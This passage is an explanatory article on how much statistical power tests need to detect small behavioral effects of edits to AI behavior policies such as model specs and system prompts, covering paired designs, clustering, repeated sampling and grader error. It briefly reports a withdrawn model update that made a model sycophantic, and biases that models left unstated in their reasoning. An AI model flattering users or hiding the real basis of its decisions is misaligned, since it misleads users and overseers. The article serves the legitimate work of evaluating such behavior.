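# Statistical Power and the Approval of Small Changes to AI Behavior Policies

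## How behavior policies are revised and approved

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to decide in advance how those models should behave, including which requests to refuse, when to ask the user a question, and how blunt to be. The written rules, system prompts and training targets they use for this make up a model's behavior policy. Developers revise these policies often, mostly in small steps, and usually test whether the new version behaves worse than the old one before releasing it. Each test uses a limited number of conversations or users, so chance affects its result. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. A test with little power to detect small effects will usually show no difference whether or not the revision did some harm, so reviewers who are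 reassured by that result will approve changes whose effects they know little about.

### The parts of a behavior policy

The best-known part of a behavior policy is the model spec, a public document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic calls the counterpart for its Claude models a constitution, and Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that developers around the world now publish such documents with little independent guidance on how to write them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some rules in a spec are hard limits that no user or developer can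 lift, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, but more are defaults, which hold until someone asks for something else.

The other parts of a behavior policy get less attention. A system prompt is text that the developer places at the start of every conversation, before the user's first message. Safety policies set more detailed rules on dangerous subjects than a public document can include, and OpenAI describes much of its Spec as a summary of work on safety and behavior done elsewhere in the company. Reward signals are the scores that steer training, and they are part of the policy because a model learns to do whatever earns a high score.

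A new system prompt takes effect immediately because it changes only the model's input. When OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it first changed the system prompt on a Sunday night. It began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about a day.

A sentence in OpenAI's Model Spec affects behavior indirectly, through training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the steps. Engineers first train a base model to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. When OpenAI chooses those signals, it considers agreement with the Model Spec along with correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. An edit to the spec therefore changes behavior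 only as far as it changes the ideal responses or the ratings, and its influence depends on how much weight the other considerations get. Anthropic's process is broadly similar. It uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data (text written by a model) and to rank responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

A model's behavior therefore often differs from the policy text. OpenAI usually aims to write its Spec zero to three months ahead of current behavior, and at the October 2026 revision it conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Training does not completely close the gap, because it cannot cover every situation and a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic makes a similar admission in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). If reviewers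 run a test on the day a new text appears, they may be comparing two versions that differ only in their text. They can instead usefully compare two trained models, or one model under two system prompts.

### How often the text changes

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which includes a copy of the later notes, adds a fifth.

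| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | New name and higher rank for the top level of authority; principles for agents that act in the world; new style of refusal |
| October 27, 2025 | Wider mental-health guidance, now including delusions and mania; new section on users' ties to other people |
| December 18, 2025 | New section for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | Clarifications on teenagers and on false premises; new section on capabilities and limits; removal of outdated guidance |
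| October 29, 2026 | New structure around five values; new guidance on context and memory; removal of most style rules; "GPT" in place of "the assistant" |

These revisions came between 45 days and eight months apart. Several combine an announced addition with other changes that the notes do not list. In October and December 2025, OpenAI mentioned minor edits for consistency and readability, and in August 2026 it mentioned "a few other small changes and copy edits". Presumably nobody at the company expected those edits to change behavior much, which is why their effect is hard to know.

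Anthropic announces revisions less often, and they are larger. It published its first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026).

OpenAI changes its models' behavior more often than it revises the Spec. In the first five months of 2026, it rewrote the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, then adjusted that model's tone less than three weeks later. In the same period, it cut teaser-style phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant's responses and made GPT-5.5 Instant use fewer bullet points. On the day of the October Spec revision, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering, but only for some users. Outside developers can build on the model that ChatGPT currently runs, and OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 2026 warns them that this model "will be regularly updated".

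### From proposal to rollout

OpenAI approves the text of the Spec separately from the models trained to follow it. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from research, product, policy, legal and other departments approves the final wording. Proposals tend to come from public complaints, ambiguities found in testing, changes in safety policy or new products. Staff settle the wording through argument, and OpenAI reports that they can often reach real consensus once they write the tradeoffs down precisely. Their agreement establishes only how the company wants a model to behave. Whether a model trained on that wording does so is an empirical question that comes up later, when a new model is a candidate for release.

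OpenAI published a detailed account of that stage in May 2025, after the GPT-4o withdrawal. The candidate first goes through offline evaluations, in which it answers fixed sets of prompts away from live users and graders score the answers for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, are a later example, with 596 prompts on 225 clauses. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that nobody has written a test for.

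Safety evaluations can block a launch. In 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Evaluations of deception and hallucination (inventing facts) served more to track progress than to stop a release. Models that might bring new capabilities also undergo red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and extra checks for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons.

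If the candidate still looks like an improvement, OpenAI runs an A/B test. It gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. It then rolls the new version out to everyone and monitors it. Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has also promised to treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative or the A/B test looks good. It has also promised to add an opt-in trial phase in some cases.

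A small edit rarely goes through this whole process alone. OpenAI often tests many minor training adjustments independently, then combines them into one updated model and evaluates that model. The last and most realistic tests therefore measure the combined effect of the adjustments, and one adjustment can mask another. The account also contains no figures for how many prompts or users these tests involve, or for how large a decline would stop a launch, so an outsider cannot work out what size of change the tests can detect.

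### Small edits and small effects

A "small change" can mean that someone altered only a few words, clauses or settings, or that the model does something only slightly more or less often. Approval procedures go wrong when reviewers confuse the two. Release notes mostly describe the edit to the text, while tests are meant to measure the effect on behavior.

The October 2026 revision was a large edit. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new text and found many reworded and relocated passages, but judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor. He based this judgment on reading the text rather than measuring behavior, and training on a reworded passage could still change behavior in ways no reader would predict. His judgment is still plausible, because some text makes no difference when the model already does what it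 describes. For example, the Spec once advised models to show their work on hard calculations, but OpenAI notes that current models learn to do this through reinforcement learning anyway, so deleting such advice should change almost nothing.

Narrow changes can also affect more than intended. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model to improve the length of responses, and withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, which mark possibly unacceptable material. In January 2026 the company lowered two settings for how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. It unintentionally lowered a third, and corrected the mistake 25 days later. Neither case involved editing a sentence in a spec, so they are only suggestive, but they do show that the people making a change may not know which behaviors it will affect.

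How much a sentence matters depends on how many conversations it affects, how far the model's current behavior is from what it prescribes, and how reliably training instills it, not on its word count. A sentence in a system prompt is present in every conversation, and replacing "when relevant" with "always" could change most answers. Effects may be even harder to predict as policies shift toward general values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new structure as a way to help models use judgment where their instructions give no explicit answer, and rewording a value could change behavior in situations the editor never considered.

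Suppose a model spec contains this clause on when the model should volunteer a warning: "If the user's plan carries a serious risk that the user has not mentioned, point it out." An editor finds that the model lectures people about dangers they plainly understand, and changes "has not mentioned" to "seems unaware of". This three-word edit looks harmless. Mowshowitz quotes a real passage on a similar subject from the October 2026 Spec, which says that a user might come to regret sending an angry email and that GPT can raise such considerations "when appropriate".

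The invented edit could lead the model to assume that users know things they don't. For example, a user might ask for a plan for a three-day fast and mention in passing that they take insulin. Under the old wording, the model should bring up the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but under the new wording it might assume that anyone on insulin already knows. The reviewers therefore need to measure the warning rate, which is the share of scenarios calling for a warning in which the model gives one. Suppose that the true rate is 80 percent under the old wording and 78 percent under the new. The reviewers don't know either number and are running the test to find out. If a million conversations a week call for such a warning, the two-point drop means that 20,000 more of them go without one.

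### What a test can detect

A coin toss illustrates the statistical terms. Suppose someone suspects that a coin is bent and can test it only by tossing it 100 times. The effect is the true difference between this coin and a fair one. If it lands heads 60 percent of the time in the long run instead of 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. No finite number of tosses reveals the effect exactly. A fair coin seldom gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, and in about seven runs out of ten the count is from 45 to 55. The typical size of this chance error is the standard error, which here is 5 percentage points.

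The tosser also needs a rule for deciding whether the coin is bent, such as calling it bent at 61 heads or more, or at 39 or fewer. Under this rule, a fair coin will be called bent in about 3.5 percent of runs. Each of these is a false alarm, and researchers commonly tolerate a rate of up to 5 percent. The opposite mistake is a missed effect, in which the coin is bent but the count falls between 40 and 60. With the 60-percent coin, this happens in about 54 percent of runs. The test's power against a 10-point effect is the remaining 46 percent.

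Power refers to an effect of a particular size. The same 100 tosses are nearly useless for detecting a coin that lands heads 52 percent of the time, because the rule flags it in about 5 percent of runs, hardly more often than it flags a fair coin. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a test would detect with a stated power, by convention 80 percent at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. For 100 tosses, it is about 14 percentage points. With 10,000 tosses, the standard error shrinks to half a percentage point, and a test at the 5 percent rate would detect the 52-percent coin about 98 times in 100.

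The warning rate behaves much like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. If the model answers 100 independent scenarios once each and its true rate is 80 percent, the measured rate has a standard error of 4 points, twice the effect the reviewers are looking for. The reviewers also face more uncertainty than someone comparing a coin with a known 50 percent, because they have to estimate the rate under both wordings. With a separate set of 100 scenarios for each wording, the worse one would appear better about one time in three.

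## How many scenarios and model samples a test needs

The reviewers can remove much of this uncertainty by running both wordings on the same scenarios and looking only at the difference on each one. Some dangers are so obvious that the model warns about them under either wording, and it nearly always overlooks others. With separate sets of scenarios, one wording could score better only because its set happened to contain more of the obvious dangers. This is a paired comparison, an old statistical technique. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies it to language models and gives a formula for how many scenarios such a test needs.

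### The sample-size formula

Version A is the model under the old wording, and version B is the model under the new wording. On any one scenario, version A has a true warning rate, x_A, which is the share of its answers that would contain a warning if it answered the same conversation endlessly. Version B's rate is x_B. The reviewers estimate these rates by taking a few answers from each version, scoring each answer 1 if it contains a warning and 0 if it doesn't, and averaging each version's scores. The formula measures noise as variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of an estimate's variance is its standard error.

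- ω² is the variance of the true difference, x_A − x_B, from one scenario to the next. It equals Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B), where the last term, the covariance, is large when both versions do well and badly on the same scenarios. This is the data noise, and pairing reduces it.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a single answer around the true rate for its scenario, averaged over all scenarios. This is the prediction noise. On a scenario where the model warns with probability q, it is q(1 − q), which is zero if the model always or never warns and 0.25 if it warns half the time.
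- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that the reviewers take from each version on each scenario. Averaging K answers divides the prediction variance by K.
- n is the number of scenarios, and δ is the effect the reviewers want to detect.

If the scenarios are independent of one another, the average difference over all of them has this standard error:

SE = √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n]

The reviewers will report a difference if the measured one is more than z_(α/2) standard errors from zero, where α is the false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5 percent, z_(α/2) is 1.96, because a normally distributed error exceeds 1.96 standard errors in one direction or the other 5 percent of the time. If there is a true effect of δ, the measured differences will scatter around δ instead of zero. For 80 percent of them to clear the bar, the bar must lie 0.84 standard errors below δ. That number is z_β,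 where β is the 20 percent chance of missing the effect. So δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Putting in the expression for SE, squaring both sides and solving for n gives the formula:

n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

At the conventional settings, the first factor is 7.85. Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many scenarios.

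In Miller's own example, testers want to detect a difference of 3 points, there is no prediction noise, and ω² is 1/9. The answer is 969 questions, from which Miller concludes that a new test should have at least 1,000. (Miller gets 1/9 by assuming scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Those assumptions actually give 1/12, and 727 questions, but the advice is still reasonable.)

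### Prediction noise and data noise

The formula is useful only with realistic variances. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimated them for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics and programming. With one answer per question, the total paired variance was usually close to p(1 − p) for a model with an average score of p.

Wang explains this with a simple model of question difficulty, in which a language model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If the two models being compared have the same true accuracy on every question, and those accuracies follow a particular U-shaped distribution with mean p, the paired variance is exactly p(1 − p), all of it prediction noise. Two separate sets of questions would give a variance of about 2p(1 − p), so pairing halves the number of questions each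 model must answer.

For the warning edit, p is 0.80 and the variance is about 0.16. Detecting the drop from 80 to 78 percent takes 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.02², or about 3,100 scenarios, with each version answering each scenario once. With separate sets, the reviewers would need about 6,500 scenarios for each wording. With only 100 scenarios, a paired test can reliably detect only differences of 11 points or more.

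Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about one sixth when Wang used the programming test SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). Testing an edited behavior policy is more like comparing those two runs than comparing unrelated models, because the versions before and after the edit usually come from the same model and behave alike on most scenarios.

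These findings come only from tests of correctness, so warnings may not follow the same pattern. Wang also did not examine groups of related questions, which can add a great deal of noise. The reviewers can easily check whether warnings follow the pattern by having the current model answer each of a few hundred scenarios several times, which gives them σ_A² directly.

Whether data noise matters depends on what the reviewers want to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, or performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on all the similar questions that a test might have included. Someone interested only in the fixed set can leave ω² out of the formula, but the reviewers of a behavior policy have to include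 it because they care about conversations that users haven't had yet. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The same summary includes an example of how the two kinds of noise can vary. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered the same question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Repeating each question would therefore help more with the logic test, and adding questions would help more with the table test.

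### The resolution of Model Spec Evals

OpenAI has published enough about its Model Spec Evals for outsiders to apply the formula. The evals use 596 short conversations as prompts to test 225 clauses, which OpenAI calls focus areas. An automated grader scores each response from 1 to 7, and 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Guo and Wolfe reported compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 82 percent for GPT-5 Instant, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, 84 percent for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

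For a rate of 87 percent, Wang's rule of thumb gives a variance of 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.113. If each version answers each prompt once and the prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points and the minimum detectable effect is 3.9 points. An unpaired analysis raises the minimum detectable effect to 5.5 points. OpenAI would need about 8,900 prompts to detect a difference of 1 point and about 890,000 to detect a difference of 0.1 points.

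OpenAI's published scores are more precise than this because the company sampled each model 20 times on each prompt, according to *Model Spec Evals*, the instructions that accompany the code. The improvement depends on how much of the variance is prediction noise. If the standard error from data noise is half of that from prediction noise, 20 answers per prompt reduce the minimum detectable effect to 1.9 points, and if it is one sixth, they reduce it to 1.1 points. The code takes only one answer per prompt by default, so an outsider who runs it as supplied gets a minimum detectable effect of 3.9 points.

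GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below the older GPT-5 Thinking. With one answer per prompt, two equally compliant models would differ by at least that much about 15 percent of the time. With 20 answers, the gap is three to five standard errors under the same two assumptions, so it is probably more than chance. However, models from different releases may fail on different prompts, which would increase ω² and weaken that conclusion.

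All these figures depend on treating the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, and it isn't obvious what that population is. Researchers wrote the prompts with help from GPT-5 and chose them to cover every text-only part of the Spec. Guo and Wolfe describe the result as a "low-resolution view" and caution that the total isn't weighted by importance or by how often each situation arises. A larger set would not solve this problem. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that more test items reduce the error in estimating performance on items of the same kind but can't establish that performance carries over to differently worded items or to real use.

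### Broad and targeted tests

A test of the whole policy is bad at detecting changes to one clause, because the clause affects few of the test's scenarios. A focus area in Model Spec Evals has 2.6 prompts on average. If an edit made a model go from always complying to never complying in one area, the total score would fall by 1/225, or 0.44 points. That is about a ninth of the smallest change the test can detect with one answer per prompt.

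The warning edit is much weaker than a reversal. Suppose it changes behavior only when the user mentions something risky without showing whether they understand the risk, as with the person who plans to fast and takes insulin. Such cases make up a tenth of the scenarios that call for a warning. The warning rate falls from 80 to 60 percent in them and stays at 80 in the rest, so the overall rate drops to 78. Suppose also that 5 percent of the scenarios in a broad test call for a warning. The edit lowers the warning rate by 20 points in 0.5 percent of the test's scenarios, so total compliance falls by 0.1 point.

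| Scenarios in the test | Share that the edit affects | Change in the score | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole policy | 0.5 percent | 0.1 point | about 890,000 |
| All that call for a warning | 10 percent | 2 points | about 3,100 |
| Only those with an ambiguous mention of a risk | 100 percent | 20 points | about 50 |

The table assumes independent scenarios and one answer from each version. The variances are 0.113 for the whole policy, 0.16 for all the warning scenarios and 0.25 for the ambiguous ones. Wang's rule can't give a value above 0.25, but even that could be too low if the ambiguous scenarios are all alike. For example, if the model had an 80 percent chance of warning on each of them under the old wording and a 60 percent chance under the new, the variance would be 0.40 and the test would need 79 scenarios. Even then, the targeted test would be thousands of times smaller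 than the broad one. If the broad test used only 596 prompts, the edit would affect about three of them, and the test would flag it 5.1 percent of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

The small test works only if the reviewers already know which situations the new wording might affect. They wrote the 50 scenarios because somebody guessed that the wording would cause trouble when users mention a risk in passing. If the wording also made the model less willing to point out a flaw in someone's business plan or a security hole in their code, the 50 scenarios would not detect that. Nobody would have written a targeted test for a side effect like OpenAI's accidental change to a third reasoning setting in GPT-5.2 Thinking.

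It is also hard to estimate harm from a targeted result. A 20-point drop matters far more if it affects one conversation in 200 than if it affects one in 200,000, and the test doesn't measure how common those conversations are. OpenAI's safety tests have the same limitation. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the report on a model's testing that accompanies its release), OpenAI explains that it built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates on those tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

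For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also ran a broader test. It took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and labeled the results automatically. This test includes different kinds of conversations in realistic proportions and can reveal problems that nobody predicted. However, a narrow change affects only a small share of the sampled conversations, as it does in real traffic.

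It makes sense to run both kinds of test, but for different purposes. The broad test is meant to catch large surprises. The targeted test should measure both the edit's intended effect and any damage it might do. The editor wanted fewer lectures, so the reviewers also need scenarios in which the user clearly understands the danger and a warning would be a nuisance. Without those scenarios, they could learn that warnings fell by 20 points where people needed them, but not whether the edit achieved its purpose.

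### Related scenarios and small tests

Testers often write one good scenario and then produce variants of it, so the scenarios aren't the separate pieces of evidence this section has assumed so far. Fifty conversations about fasting on insulin, with different names and ages, may contain little more information than one.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests like this. A cluster is a group of related scenarios, such as questions about the same passage. For each pair of scenarios in a cluster, the tester multiplies one score's deviation from the average by the other's. The tester then adds up these products, divides by n², where n is the total number of scenarios, and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If scores in a cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with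 many questions per passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Offsetting a threefold increase takes about nine times as many questions. The increase varies a lot between tests. The factor was 1.88 on a test that asks the same mathematics questions in several languages and 1.10 on another reading test.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing sets of 100 school mathematics problems in different ways. When each problem came from a different template, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points between sets. When the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95 percent confidence interval, which is meant to contain the true score 95 times in 100, did so only about half the time.

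The usual planning formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scenarios per template and ρ is the correlation between scores from the same template. In Qiu's mathematics problems, ρ was 0.74. If the differences between the two wordings were as strongly correlated, 50 warning scenarios made from five templates would give as much information as between six and seven independent ones. On SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are software projects, ρ was only about 0.04, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random increased the spread by a quarter.

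The reviewers can estimate ρ from earlier tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu predicted the typical increase in spread with a median error of 1 percent, using results from as few as three earlier systems. The reviewers should calculate ρ from the differences between versions, because pairing may cancel part of what variants have in common. For Model Spec Evals, a correlation of 0.3 between prompts on the same clause would raise the 3.9-point figure to 4.7 points.

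Adding scenarios does not reduce errors that affect every scenario. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that rephrasing a prompt or changing the model that scores the answers can reverse rankings. If all 3,100 warning scenarios open with the same system prompt, the reviewers have tested the edit under only that prompt.

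Small tests have a further problem. The number 1.96 assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which is nearly true for averages of thousands of scores but often not for averages of a few dozen. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true scores and checked how often standard 95 percent intervals contained them. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true score 92.5 percent of the time. Standard intervals also performed poorly in small paired and clustered tests. When a model passes every question, the standard interval shrinks to zero width, even though the true pass rate is still uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method designed for proportions, and report that both are accurate even in small tests of a single model. For paired or clustered results, they recommend Bayesian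 methods that account for the pairing or clustering.

For the 50-scenario test, the reviewers can use an exact sign test, which doesn't rely on the normal distribution. They count only the scenarios on which one version warned and the other didn't. Suppose there are 14 of these, and in 12 only the old wording produced a warning. If the edit made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 12 to 2 or worse in either direction would have a probability of 1.3 percent. An 11-to-3 split has a probability of 5.7 percent and wouldn't count as significant. Because the possible results come in such large steps, the test's power is about 70 percent instead of the planned 80, so 60 scenarios would be safer than 50.

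### The size of measured effects

This planning depends on a guess about δ, so it helps to know how large real behavioral effects are. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden biases in seven models that screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing, and counted how often the decision changed. They kept only the biases that the models rarely gave as a reason for their decisions. These 52 biases ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points, with a median of 3.1. Earlier work on the same job applications had found biases of 6 to 12 points, but mostly without asking the models to reason before deciding.

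These tests were large for the field, with 766 to 2,500 pairs of applications for each bias. Because the researchers tested each model for dozens of possible biases, they set a false-alarm rate much stricter than 5 percent. They put their typical minimum detectable effect at 4 to 5 points. They regard their estimates as lower bounds because strict thresholds remove borderline findings. However, the estimates are more likely to overstate than understate the usual size of a bias, because small biases were the most likely to go undetected.

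Their results also show that pairing can roughly halve the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. The published confidence interval, which uses a method for independent samples, is ±3.3 points. The paired test's published significance level implies a margin of about ±1.6 points.

In this study, every pair of applications contained the attribute being tested, so the 3-point biases are comparable to results from a targeted test. A broad test would dilute them. OpenAI's changes between GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant together raised compliance on Model Spec Evals by 2 points. An edit to one clause will usually have a much smaller effect.

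### What repeated sampling can achieve

Writing thousands of realistic, unrelated scenarios is slow, but generating another answer to an existing scenario takes seconds. If most of the variance is prediction noise, reviewers can make up for a shortage of scenarios by taking many answers to each. In another of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, ω² is 1/9, and σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6. Taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to about 7.5. Further answers would help less and less, because they don't reduce ω².

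Ten answers from each version on about 380 scenarios can detect the drop from 80 to 78 percent with the same power as one answer from each on 3,100. This assumes that the edit causes the only true differences between the versions. ω² is then only 0.0036, because nine tenths of the scenarios don't change.

The broad test is a more extreme case. Suppose the summed prediction variance, σ_A² + σ_B², is 0.1, slightly below the total Wang's rule predicts at 87 percent compliance. If the edit is again the only source of change, a 20-point shift in 0.5 percent of scenarios makes ω² about 0.0002.

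| Answers per scenario | Scenarios | Total answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 790,000 | about 790,000 |
| 100 | about 9,400 | about 940,000 |
| No limit | about 1,600 | No limit |

Taking 100 answers per scenario cuts the number of scenarios the reviewers must write by 99 percent, but each version still has to produce nearly a million answers. The last row is a minimum, because a set of 1,600 scenarios contains only about eight that the edit affects.

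The assumption that nothing else changes is plausible when the reviewers compare one model under two system prompts that differ by three words, but less plausible when they compare two separately trained models. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Wang compared models that differed only in these random choices and found that, on one question-answering test, they differed significantly more often than chance errors in testing could explain. If retraining typically moved the true rate on each scenario up or down by 5 points, the broad test with 100 answers per scenario would need about 29,000 scenarios instead of 9,400. Even then, a significant difference wouldn't prove that the edit caused it. To show that, the developer would have to train several models on each wording.

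Some testers try to remove prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against it. At a temperature of zero, a model will always warn in a scenario where it would have warned 60 percent of the time, and never warn in one where it would have warned 40 percent of the time. This removes the noise within each scenario but increases the differences between scenarios. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the variance between questions triples. The reviewers would also be testing a model that behaves differently from the one their users have.

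Grading costs more than generating the answers. In the sample run in OpenAI's instructions, GPT-4o mini used about 260,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) to answer 587 prompts once. The grader used 33 million, because it reads the whole Model Spec along with each answer. At that rate, grading 940,000 answers once would take about 53 billion tokens for each version. A grader for the targeted test needs to read only the clause on warnings. Testing two versions on 50 scenarios produces 100 answers, which a person could read in an afternoon.

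## What human raters and automated judges add to the error

Someone still has to decide which of those 100 answers contain a warning. Suppose the model tells the user who plans to fast while taking insulin that it might be worth checking with a doctor. One rater counts this as a warning because it urges caution, and another doesn't because it never mentions low blood sugar. Scores come from people or from a judge, a language model that scores another model's responses, and both make mistakes. The sample size calculations so far assume that every score is correct.

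### Careless errors and different readings

Some disagreements between raters are errors, as when someone overlooks a warning in the last line of a long answer. Others arise because careful readers differ about what the policy requires. Reviewers can distinguish the two by giving raters some of the same answers again a few weeks later, because careless raters will often contradict their earlier scores, while raters who read the policy differently will mostly repeat theirs. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, cite earlier research that attributes most disagreement on individual items to ambiguity or differences in perspective rather than noise.

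Adding more raters averages out careless errors but not differences in interpretation. If 40 percent of competent raters think a warning has to name the danger, a panel of 100 will split roughly 60 to 40, and a majority vote will hide the split.

What raters count as a warning can also change the size of the effect. Suppose 70 percent of answers under the old wording name the danger and another 10 percent only hint at it, while the shares under the new wording are 64 and 14 percent. Raters who accept hints will see warnings fall from 80 to 78 percent, while raters who don't will see a drop three times as large, from 70 to 64 percent. Hiring more raters can't settle which figure is right, so the reviewers have to decide before the test whether a hint counts. Suppose they decide that it does, so they are still looking for a two-point drop.

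OpenAI wrote such decisions into its Model Spec Evals. Each prompt has a short rubric, a note on what compliance means in that conversation. Guo and Wolfe report that the team checked the rubrics by writing hypothetical responses, having people label them as compliant or not, and comparing the labels with the automated grader's verdicts. When the two differed, the team investigated whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong.

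### Agreement on model-spec compliance

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) measured how well judges agree about compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. Its generated scenarios force a model to choose between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a company board wants a paragraph that promises, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve costs. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the whole Spec and decided whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied.

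Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 36 percent and Gemini 37 percent. Claude and o3 agreed on 68 percent of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72 percent, and o3 and Gemini on 77 percent. Judges who flagged responses at random at these rates would agree about 52 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the judges achieved, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

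Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the Spec. In one case, a user asked for a bank's formula for assessing loan risk, and the model gave a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted the answer because it was educational and revealed nothing confidential. o3 rejected it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Both positions are defensible, so clarifying the Spec would help more than improving the judge.

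The measured failure rate also depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In the scenarios where the OpenAI models' behavior differed most, all five models failed 9.7 percent of the time by majority vote of the judges, and 49.4 percent of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

These judges were models, and the scenarios were deliberately hard, so people scoring ordinary conversations might agree more often. The figures still give a rough idea of how accurate a judge might be. If each response had one right answer, and two equally accurate judges made independent mistakes, agreement of 68 to 77 percent would mean that each judge was right 80 to 87 percent of the time.

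### How scoring errors shrink an effect

Accuracy of 80 or 90 percent may sound sufficient for an average over thousands of answers. However, scoring errors make a real difference between two versions look smaller, and a larger test doesn't restore it. Two numbers describe a scorer, whether human or automated. Sensitivity is the share of answers containing a warning that the scorer marks as containing one. Specificity is the share of answers without a warning that the scorer marks as lacking one. If the true warning rate is x, the measured rate y is:

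y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The first term counts the warnings that the scorer recognizes, and the second counts the ones it wrongly sees in answers that have none. If the scorer is equally accurate on both versions, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes everything that doesn't depend on x:

observed effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for language-model judges. The multiplier is Youden's J, a statistic medical researchers use to rate diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses.

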